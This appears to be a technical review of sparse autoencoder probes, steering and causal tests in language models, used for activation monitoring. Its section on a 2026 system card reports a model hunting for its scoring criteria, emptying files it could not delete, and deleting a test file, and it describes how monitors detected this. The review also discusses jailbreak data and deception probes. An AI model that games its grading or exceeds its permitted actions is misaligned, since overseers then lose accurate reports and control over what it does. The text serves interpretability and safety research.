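They had not expected SAEs to help much in this easy setting. They then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The procedure now chose SAE probes on up to 40 tasks, but average performance didn't improve at any setting. To test the effect of noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Because validation data with wrong labels can't be used to pick a method reliably, they compared a single SAE probe (k = 128) directly with logistic regression, and again found no advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work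 on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that SAE probes had at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, when they picked each winner by its test score. They concluded that these wins were probably luck, because validation scores could not reliably identify the better method.

Across eight SAE designs released from 2023 to 2024, probes performed slightly better with newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

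A reader commenting on the *Takeaways* post argued that even an ideal SAE might lose this contest. Some tasks may depend on dozens of the model's concepts, while a sparse probe can use only k features. Others may depend on a concept that the model doesn't represent linearly at layer 20. A dense method can still do fairly well in both cases by combining many weak clues. Someone who replied agreed that using one layer for every task somewhat favours dense probes, but doubted that it made a big difference. The objection seems right, so losing on these tasks doesn't prove that the features are wrong, though it is a good reason not to choose sparse probes as detectors.

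### What the dictionary loses

A sparse probe can underperform because k features are too few, or because the SAE has discarded information that adding more features can't recover. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an experiment in 2025 that helps to separate these explanations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20. They labelled a prompt harmful if it made a harmful request, even if a jailbreak (wording designed to get around the model's refusals) led the model to comply.

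The harmful requests came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Some prompts also contained jailbreaks, and others contained harmful-looking text with an innocent task, such as counting its words. The transfer test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples in this shifted test set.

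The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single feature fit even the training data. Sparse probes with between 5 and 20 features came close to the dense probe on familiar data but were distinctly worse on shifted data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ in place of the real activation h. Because ĥ = Dz + c, the score of a probe with direction w is

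w·ĥ = w·c + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. The sum runs over every active feature, so the limit of k no longer applies. If this probe does worse than one trained on h, some of what the dense probe was using must lie in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The losses were:

| SAE | Training data | Held-out data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
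| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Reconstruction with the original SAE barely reduced the probe's performance on familiar data, but the loss was more than twenty times as large on the shifted set. A likely reason is that familiar prompts contain many overlapping clues to harmful intent, so the probe can do without a few of them, whereas the shifted prompts contain fewer of those clues. Testing reconstruction only on familiar prompts would not have revealed the larger loss. The team had fine-tuned the SAE because the original was not trained on conversations that the model itself produced. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between sparse and dense probes but reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, so it may have helped mainly by concentrating the concept in fewer features.

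Smith and colleagues do not think lost information explains the whole result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts in a muddled form. The SAE may also represent misleading cues as cleanly as genuine ones, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the genuine ones. They said they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones from other groups.

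### Combining evidence from many tokens

These probes mostly read one token, but the evidence in a long message may be spread across many. SAE features make it easy to gather this evidence by max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Max-pooling raw activations makes little sense, because the individual entries have no meaning of their own and their highest values come from unrelated tokens.

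Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that max-pooled SAE probes slightly outperformed dense ones on a single dataset about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the dense methods 2.2% of the time, and max-pooling raised this to 19.6%. But the dense methods were still reading one token, so they added a dense probe that could also gather evidence:

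score = Σₜ aₜ(hₜ·v), with aₜ = softmaxₜ(hₜ·q)

This probe learns a direction q to set each token's weight aₜ and a direction v to read the property. When practitioners could choose between last-token and pooled versions of both kinds of probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent benefit of SAEs had come from using more tokens.

This matters for the most favourable of the large comparisons, which came from OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared four ways of monitoring text with a version of GPT-4o:

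- ask the model a yes-or-no question about the text and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No"
- train a dense probe on the last token of the text
- add the question after the text, then train a dense probe on the last token ("prompted probing")
- max-pool the features of an SAE with about 512,000 features and train a probe on the 1,000 that differ most between classes

They used 2,610 expert-labelled passages to test for harassment and violence, 10,000 question-answer pairs to test whether the model's answer was correct, and about 10,000 film reviews to test for sentiment.

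With enough training data, every kind of probe could beat asking the model, most clearly at spotting wrong answers. Prompted probes needed the fewest examples, and SAE probes did about as well when there was plenty of data. Both generally beat the plain dense probe. The exception was sentiment, where max-pooled SAE probes fell behind when there were few examples. The last token of a review already seems to summarise its sentiment, so the other tokens mostly add noise. Combining prompting with SAE features added little benefit over using either alone, perhaps because both gather scattered information in one place.

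Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if the monitor can use extra computation each time it runs, and SAE probes if extra computation is possible only beforehand, to train the SAE. The second recommendation is less secure because their SAE probes used every token, while the plain dense probe used only one. Max-pooling or averaging the raw activations did not help, but they did not try a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe would have narrowed the gap. Tillman and Mossing do show that a small sparse probe can be useful. With all the training data, ten features were enough for competitive performance on harassment.

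### Why sparse probes transfer poorly

Separately from the DeepMind result, Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse probes often transferred worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. The case for sparse probes had seemed strongest on such shifted data. Of the eight tasks tested, some used test prompts in another language, some replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two came from harder versions of standard benchmarks.

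They traced one failure to a feature described as "mentions of living rooms", which the sparse probe relied on to detect the phrase "living room". That feature alone had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 on French. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French. Its description was correct for the texts that people had examined, but didn't indicate this limit. Being able to read a probe's features therefore gives little protection against a shift in the data that nobody has tested.

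Misleading features explained less of the drop in AUROC. They asked one language model to describe the eight main features for a task and another to rank them by relevance, then dropped the least relevant. This raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a question-answering task, far less than the shift had lowered it.

OpenAI's results fit the language explanation. Max-pooled SAE probes transferred worse than plain dense probes when Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, but the gap was much smaller when they trained on single messages and tested on conversations.

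A probe on sparse autoencoder features may fail on new data because no feature transfers or because the selection step picks the wrong ones. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied how Gemma 2 represents whether a question is answerable. They chose features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages, some of which the passage does not answer. They then tested the same features on other kinds of answerability. One dataset had questions about the result of an equation that might contain an undefined variable. Another had questions about the age of a person who might be a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or an unknown, such as Tania Scott.

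On SQuAD, the best single features were about 80% accurate at layer 31, and the dense probe was about 90% accurate. Both transferred inconsistently to other datasets. The features and the probe did well on the equation dataset. A few features matched the dense probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD, and a few did considerably better than the probe on the celebrity dataset, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Using several features together improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

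At layer 20, the SAE contained good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Much of the problem therefore lies in the selection. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the SAE splits a broad concept such as answerability into several narrower features, and that a search on one dataset finds only the features that matter for that dataset. The good features are of limited use to somebody building a detector, who would need labelled examples from the new setting to find them and could use the same examples to retrain a dense probe.

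### Known and unknown concepts

All these studies start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and Peng and colleagues think SAEs are weakest at this kind of task. Their most persuasive argument for using SAEs to find unknown concepts instead is that a feature's errors matter less there. Every text a feature misses is a mistake if the feature is used as a detector, but a researcher who uses it only to suggest a concept can check the suggestion some other way and then discard the feature. For example, if a feature suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise directly and see whether the pattern holds. The "living rooms" feature's failure in French would do little harm in this kind of work.

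The paper cites experiments led by Movva, one of its two lead authors, that used SAE features to generate hypotheses about what predicts a measured outcome. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Comparing against these baselines gives stronger evidence than a list of interesting features would.

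Debugging a dataset tests the argument well, because the researcher knows the labels but not what a classifier might exploit. When DeepMind's team first compared HarmBench with Alpaca, one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this difference and some others in formatting before training the probes described above. The SAE may therefore have contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect result on shifted data.

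Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic-regression probe also exposed the flaw, although they had first thought that only an SAE could. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its score was highest on punctuation.

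Some sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, were mislabelled. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many sentences where it disagreed with the labels really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression on the raw activations also picked out mislabelled sentences. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature was more accurate than a sparse probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than the dense probe. The feature was less able to reproduce the labelling errors, which makes it useful for finding them. But all three had about the same accuracy on the whole sample, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

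SAEs help with unknown concepts, but simple baselines can work there too. The remaining advantage of SAEs is partly convenience, since public websites already show the texts that activate each feature. Kantamneni and Engels also point out that a dense probe combines everything it has learned into one score. If the misleading cue were only the second or third most important cue the probe responded to, the highest-scoring texts might not reveal it, whereas an SAE would list it separately. That seems plausible, but the two datasets are not a test of it, because the dense method succeeded on both. Smith and colleagues were not sure they would have noticed the question marks with dense probes alone.

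Automatic descriptions of features also need checking when the aim is discovery. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### From a noticed feature to a monitor

Researchers can also discover features first and then use them for detection. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using SAE features to monitor the model during training. Most of the features came from concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, cheating on tasks and distress. An automated pipeline wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept to find the matching features. Researchers then added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. They recorded each feature's highest activation on a regular sample of training transcripts and flagged transcripts where it was in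 the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction about the concept, before people reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work. In another, a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature was active as the model emptied files it had no tool to delete. Each monitor was in effect a sparse probe with k = 1, a threshold and no trained weights. This method doesn't need a large labelled dataset, and the later review removes many of the false alarms. The published examples can't show how many worrying transcripts the features missed, or whether the features helped cause the behaviour.

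An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for, but only if it has a feature for that concept. The same system card describes a case where the feature was missing. After the model deleted a test file, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions repeatedly produced phrases about grading, although the model had not mentioned grading. The researchers found SAE features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and they suspected that their SAEs were too small to have learned one.

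For a related concept, the model's awareness of being tested, a dense probe was not a reliable substitute. Anthropic built one from the average difference between prompts that described a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the written descriptions, which can also include invented details. By September, the review of model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 used a natural language autoencoder, which produces written explanations of activations, to search flagged transcripts for things the model had not put into words.

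## Whether the model uses the features a probe reads

Dense probes have mostly been the better detectors, so researchers often have a dense probe that works and want to know what it detects. They can find out by splitting its score into contributions from SAE features. The features that contribute most may not explain the model's behaviour, because a feature can raise a probe's score without affecting what the model does next. To find out whether a feature affects the model, researchers have to change it, or at least estimate the effect of changing it from the model's gradients.

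### Splitting a probe score into features

As in the DeepMind experiment, a probe's score on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ is the constant w·c plus a term zᵢ(w·dᵢ) for each feature, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. The real activation h is ĥ + e, where e is whatever the reconstruction misses, so the score on h is

w·h = Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·c + w·e

This equation is exact. The term w·c is the same on every prompt, so differences in the probe's score between prompts come from the features and the error. Most analyses drop the error term, which is safe only if w·e is small. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee this, because SAE training penalises the total length of e, with no extra penalty on the part along w.

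Tiwari and colleagues took a published probe that distinguishes correct code from code that hard-codes the answers to visible tests, and applied it to Qwen3-8B. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the error term. When they ablated 50 features chosen to account for the probe's score, the probe's classification changed for 32.7% of the reconstructions but only 2.1% of the real activations. The features explained the probe's behavior on reconstructions, but in practice the probe would be applied to real activations.

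### Alignment and contribution

Researchers can rank features by alignment, |w·dᵢ|, or by contribution, zᵢ(w·dᵢ). Alignment depends only on the weights of the probe and the SAE, so it gives one list for all prompts. Contribution also depends on how active the feature is, so it varies by prompt, and researchers have to average it across prompts to get a single list.

Neither number involves the model's output. Let g be the output's gradient with respect to h, which measures how fast the output rises as h moves in each direction. Ablating feature i moves h by −zᵢdᵢ, so the predicted change in the output, using the gradient, is −zᵢ(g·dᵢ).

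Suppose that activations have two dimensions, that the probe direction is w = (2, 0), and that the gradient is g = (0, 1). Three features are active on a prompt, and the SAE has no offset or error:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Activation | 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment with the probe | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the probe score | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
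| Predicted loss of output if ablated | 0 | 2.4 | 2 |

Feature 1 has the highest alignment, but it is barely active and contributes only 0.2 to the probe score of 3.8. Ablating it would not change the output. Feature 3 affects the output, but the probe cannot detect it. Only feature 2 affects both the output and the probe score. A researcher who ranked features by alignment and studied the top one would conclude that the model does not use what the probe detects. One who ranked them by contribution would study feature 2 and conclude that the model does use it.

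Ablating the whole probe direction gives a different result again. The activation here is (1.9, 4.4), and removing the part along w leaves (0, 4.4). The output doesn't change, because it depends only on the second number. Ablating feature 2 leaves (0.1, 2) and lowers the output by 2.4, because feature 2 also writes in a direction that the probe ignores. Removing a probe direction and removing the features behind the score are therefore separate tests that can give different results.

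Alignment is misleading in this example because it depends only on the feature's decoder direction and leaves out its activation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction. In the extreme case, described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a decoder direction can match a real property perfectly while the encoder never activates the feature when that property is present. Ablating the feature would then subtract nothing.

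When an active feature is ablated, the effect on the output depends more on the feature's direction than on the size of the edit. Liu and Deng chose features whose decoder directions pointed towards a coherent group of output tokens, such as forms of the word "perfect". They paired each one with another feature that was active at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. Across 16 sets of 100 pairs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen feature changed the logit of its top token more than ablating its partner did in 88–100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen features and 0.02 to 0.13 for their partners.

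### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues carried out the comparison on a real probe, the TTPD truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used 1,600 factual statements about cities, translations, inventors and similar topics, and instructed the model to answer deceptively in every case. They measured the model's output as the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False" at the last token of the prompt.

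They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features twice, first by alignment with the probe and then by the average size of the gradient of the True–False margin with respect to each feature's activation. The top 16 of each ranking shared 2 features, the top 100 shared 12 and the top 200 shared 22. This is far more overlap than chance would produce (0.6 features in the top 100), but most of the features closest to the probe direction are not among those to which the answer is most sensitive.

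They then ablated features and counted changed answers, comparing features on both lists ("shared") with features high on only the probe's list and with random features. They also built a set, the "mask", that takes activation into account. They gave each feature a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that Σ aᵢzᵢ(w·dᵢ) matched the probe score, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. The penalty removes features that contribute little, so the mask roughly ranks features by contribution. Only 3 of its top 16 features were also in the top 16 by alignment.

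| What they ablated | Flip rate | Relative change in the probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features from the activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top 16 by alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |
| The full probe direction | 18.1% | not given |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips do not come from garbled output. They do not come from the size of the edit either. Ablating the top 16 features by alignment removed 13.9% of the activation's length, while ablating the shared features removed 5.7% and flipped twice as many answers.

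The results in *Decodability is not Causality* are more favorable to probes than its title. The full probe direction does affect the answer, and 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe score have almost the same effect. These features also change the probe score more than any other set. Ranking features by alignment failed, as it did in the three-feature example, and Tiwari and colleagues say so in their conclusion.

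The gradient ranking's weak result has a similar explanation. The gradient with respect to zᵢ is g·dᵢ, which also leaves out how active the feature is. In the three-feature example, it would rank feature 3 first, although ablating feature 2 has a larger effect. It is harder to explain why features on both lists do better than the top features on either one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap keeps only features that are both active and aligned, but neither ranking measures activation, and they report almost no correlation between activation and the gradient ranking (r = 0.07).

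Both rankings also ignore signs, so a feature that supports "True" can sit next to one that supports "False", and ablating more features can have a smaller effect. As more of the shared features were ablated, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126, because ablating the last 30 pushed the answer back the other way.

The difference between shared and probe-only features shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The flip rates were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones, with 28 features in each set, compared with 1.0% for random features. The difference between shared and probe-only features is about 30 statements out of 800, and it is probably real, because the order of the three sets was the same in five other resamples of the data. But the probe-only features had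 more than two-thirds of the effect of the shared ones in this test, so it would be wrong to say that the model ignores them. Tiwari and colleagues do not report a held-out result for the mask, although its training never used the model's answers, so it had less opportunity to overfit them.

In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the rates also differed, with 12% of "True" answers and 4% of "False" answers changing. The ablation did not make the model more honest, since its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to carry evidence for answering "True", and removing them makes "False" more likely whether or not it is correct. So although the probe came from research on deception,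 the experiment does not identify a mechanism for deceiving.

The effect also varied by topic. With equal numbers of statements from each of twelve categories, the overall flip rate was 8.1%. It was 24.3% for Spanish–English translations and zero for plain statements about animals and negated statements about inventors. In those last two categories, the model may have been too confident for a small edit to change its answer. The flip rate counts only changed answers, so it can miss an effect on the margin. These results come from one layer and one SAE in one model. How far alignment and contribution diverge elsewhere will depend on how unevenly the features are active.

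### Why observation cannot fix the effect of an intervention

Ranking by contribution worked well for the truth probe. However, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, no statistic computed from ordinary runs of the model can make interventions unnecessary.

The argument is easiest to follow with two prompts. Let x₁ and x₂ be their activations, let F(x) be the output the model would produce from an activation x, and let v be a direction at right angles to x₁ − x₂. Now imagine a second model whose later layers compute

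Fₜ(x) = F(x) + t v·(x − x₁)

On both prompts the added term is zero, so the two models produce identical activations and outputs. Every correlation, probe weight and difference between classes is therefore the same for both. But adding εv to the activation raises the second model's output by εt more than the first's. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

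More prompts help because each one can show how the output varies along one more direction. But n prompts differ from each other in at most n − 1 directions, and activations have thousands of dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts of a group differed.

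The proof matters less in practice than it may seem to. A large and varied set of prompts could in principle cover every direction, and the proof would then no longer apply. The proof also treats the later layers as an unknown function, but researchers who can read activations nearly always have the weights too and can compute the gradient directly. The proof shows only that observed activations and outputs are not enough on their own to support a claim about the effect of an intervention.

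### Three reasons a probe gives the wrong prediction

Guo and colleagues then compare a probe's prediction with the first-order effect computed from the gradient. Their probe is simpler than a truth probe. For each feature, they regress the model's log-probability for the correct answer on d·h, the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction at the last token. The slope is the probe coefficient, and multiplying it by the average size of an edit gives the change the probe predicts. This set-up should favour the probe, because the probe is fitted to the same output that the intervention is meant to change.

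They show that the difference between the two numbers splits exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

"Curvature" stands here for what they call the Stein residual. They give a small example in which each term is the whole of the difference:

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
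| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variables | (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | ablate | −0.5 | −1 |

In the curvature example, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the output curve is steeper than the line at both points. The probe measures how the output changes between prompts, while the effect of a small intervention depends on how the output changes near each prompt.

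The omitted-variable example, H = (X, X), is the most important for sparse features. The two parts of the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second part. A probe on the first part fits the data perfectly and predicts that raising that part by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising only the first part doesn't change the output. The probe's prediction can fail in the same way when an SAE splits one concept between features that are active together, or when the probe reads one token and the model uses a correlated activation at another token.

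The covariance term arises because an ablation removes more from the activation on some prompts than on others. In the example, it removes 2 on the prompts where the output is sensitive to the activation and nothing on the rest. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope leaves out this covariance. Sparse features are especially prone to this error because they are inactive most of the time.

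The last example also shows that a gradient can misestimate the effect of an ablation. The complete ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and doesn't change it on the others, so the actual average change is −0.5. This matches the probe's prediction, but the first-order effect is twice as large. Gradients accurately measure the effect of very small changes, but the change made by an ablation may be large.

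### How large the errors are in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the errors in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. When they chose features with a statistical importance test called FDFI, the first-order effect of steering was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model.

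Some of that gap is noise, because with so few prompts in a group, a regression slope can come out large by chance and make the true effect look small beside it. Guo and colleagues simulated the case where the coefficients differ from the effects only through sampling error, and got median ratios of 7% to 23%. None of the 20,000 simulated medians was as low as the observed one in any model, so the gap is real, but the figure of 2.8% to 4.6% exaggerates it.

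They also compared both predictions with the effects of real interventions. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the gradient's prediction had the right sign and was closer than the probe's for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This mostly checks that the calculation is correct, since a gradient by definition gives the effect of a tiny step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

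In a harder test, which ablated one feature at a time, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where there was a change. The probe was right in only 17–35%, which is below chance, because a prediction of zero counted as wrong and the probe predicted zero whenever the feature was inactive at the last token, the only one it read. A separate breakdown gives a fairer idea of how often the probe gets the direction wrong. In the 331 combinations of feature and task for which the probe and the gradient both predicted a non-negligible change, they agreed on its sign in 217 (66%), which is better than chance but not reliable.

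Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to averages over all positions in the prompt. These probes rarely predicted zero, but they still overstated the first-order effects, typically by a factor of 3 to 18.

The gradient prediction becomes less accurate as the steering step grows. When the step equalled the feature's highest observed activation, the error was more than half the size of the prediction for 4–24% of the FDFI features, depending on the model. At five times that step, that share rose to 65–74%. The gradient prediction was still closer than the probe coefficient in nearly every case, but neither predicted the effect well. Anyone steering strongly enough to visibly change a model's behaviour would need to measure the effect at that strength.

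These errors affect which features a researcher would choose. With a steering step equal to the highest activation, choosing by gradient found the feature with the strongest steering response in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. Choosing by probe coefficient found it in 1, and random choice would have found it in about 3. With a step five times as large, choosing by gradient found it in only 5.

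Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt they selected afterwards. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to 35.3%, while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3% with an edit a quarter of the size.

In a further test, they chose up to ten features per task and ablated them together on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. In 24 of the 28, they also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the difference between class averages, the rule Kantamneni and colleagues used to build sparse probes. The advantage over FDFI was smaller and could be due to the choice of tasks. These results are expected, since the gradient method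 is designed to find large effects, and a large effect isn't always the one a researcher wants. But the comparison does show that selecting features by correlation can miss much of the influence on the output.

### Detecting a property and controlling it

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by trying to control models. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, they report that the features that best predict a behaviour are often not the best ones for changing it, which they call the "predict/control discrepancy". They steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as coffee or San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. Steering with probes or SAE features generally worked less well than steering with the logit lens, which translates activations into tokens using the model's own output matrix. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than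 any of these methods when the researchers also considered the coherence of the text.

The logit lens had an advantage in this test because success meant mentioning particular words, and the lens's directions correspond to words. That advantage is still informative, because the lens gets its directions from what the output layer reads, whereas a probe gets them from what varies with the label.

SAE features differ in the same way. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature's top tokens describe when it is active, and the output score measures how well they describe what it makes the model write. One feature in Gemma 2 was active on tokens like "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary", instead of writing about primary things.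 Few features scored high on both, and high input scores tended to occur at different layers from high output scores. Features with high output scores were better for steering.

Liu and Deng found a similar pattern in the weights of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. In early layers, many features had encoders that matched particular input tokens, but almost none had decoders that pointed towards particular output tokens. By the last layer, more than half had such decoders. The pattern was different in Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens. A probe placed at an early layer of Llama may therefore find mainly features that respond to what the prompt contains. Such features can still influence the answer through later layers, but their decoder directions don't show that influence.

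Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break the effect of a steering direction into factors. They measure a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it. To first order, the change in this probability is the product of three numbers:

- how much a step along the direction changes the logits at all
- how much room the prompt leaves for the concept's tokens to become more likely
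- how closely the changes in the logits match the concept's tokens

Steering fails if any of the three factors is near zero. In tests of 50 concepts in four models, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect of steering by 84% compared with a high value, and a low value of the second reduced it by 95%. With a low value of the third, steering could suppress the concept instead of promoting it.

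A probe's training does not reward any of these factors. The logits were sensitive to only a small part of the activation space, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, and the directions varied with the prompt. A step along a probe direction changed the logits only 38% more than a step in a random direction. A step along the difference between the two classes' average activations, which is even simpler to compute, changed them 26% more than a step along the probe direction.

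Shafran and Geva then retrained the probes to use only the 128 directions to which the logits were most sensitive. Steering improved by 17% in Llama and by 118% in Gemma, with the other two models in between, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. So the original probes relied partly on directions that help detection a little but barely affect the output. However, the restricted probes mostly only matched the difference between averages at steering, so they are more useful as a demonstration than as a new way to steer.

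Their results also cast doubt on the idea that a model uses a fixed list of features for a concept. The best directions for promoting the same concept in different prompts mostly had cosine similarities below 0.2 with each other. A direction taken from one prompt and applied to another kept at most 40% of its match with the concept's tokens. A feature can therefore matter a great deal on a few prompts but barely change an average over a dataset, such as a flip rate.

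Some properties, such as language, are easier to control. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction that separates languages was a reliable way to change the language in which several models answered, although the best layer varied by model. Removing the direction did not completely erase the language, which suggests that the models also represent it elsewhere. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. But features whose directions resemble a probe's tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones. Similarity to a probe looks more useful here than in the truth-probe experiment, perhaps because steering sets a feature's strength from outside, so it matters less that the feature is normally inactive.

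### What a probe-selected list is good for

If the SAE's reconstruction keeps most of the probe score, a list of features ranked by contribution can explain what raised the score on a given prompt and show whether the probe relies on something irrelevant, such as question marks. Whether the model uses those features doesn't matter for this purpose, because a probe that relies on a shortcut is a bad detector either way. A ranking by alignment is less suitable even for explaining a probe, because many of the listed features may rarely be active.

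The list is also a reasonable place to look for features that affect behaviour. In the truth-probe experiment, choosing features by contribution narrowed 16,384 down to 16 that had nearly the same effect as the whole probe direction. Researchers who have the weights can improve the search by calculating zᵢ(g·dᵢ) for every feature, which takes only one backward pass per prompt. This also finds features that affect the output but that the probe can't detect, such as feature 3 in the example.

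A list of the features a probe reads cannot show that the model uses them, and a feature's probe coefficient is a poor estimate of how much, or in which direction, the output would change if the feature were edited. Before making either claim, researchers need to ablate or steer the features at the strength they care about, on prompts that were not used to choose them, and compare the results with those of similar-sized edits to other features. Signed changes in the output are more informative than how often the answer flips alone, because they show whether the features cancel each other out and whether the edit merely favours one answer.

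A feature that fails this test may still matter, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as may have happened with the French-text neuron. The feature may also affect an output nobody measured, such as a word several tokens later. Or the SAE may have no feature for what the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Directions they built from labels, such as which name was repeated, controlled the model's answer better than SAE features did. When two relevant concepts were present in the same activation, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight, so no ranking of the SAE's features could have recovered the other.

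## How transcoders trace a computation from feature to feature

SAEs can list the features present before and after an MLP block, but they don't show how the earlier features produced the later ones. A neuron responds to several features at once, so the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Suppose features x and y feed a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the neuron's output by 1 when y is 1, but has no effect when y is 0. No single number can therefore describe the effect of x on later computation, and a typical SAE feature involves a great many neurons.

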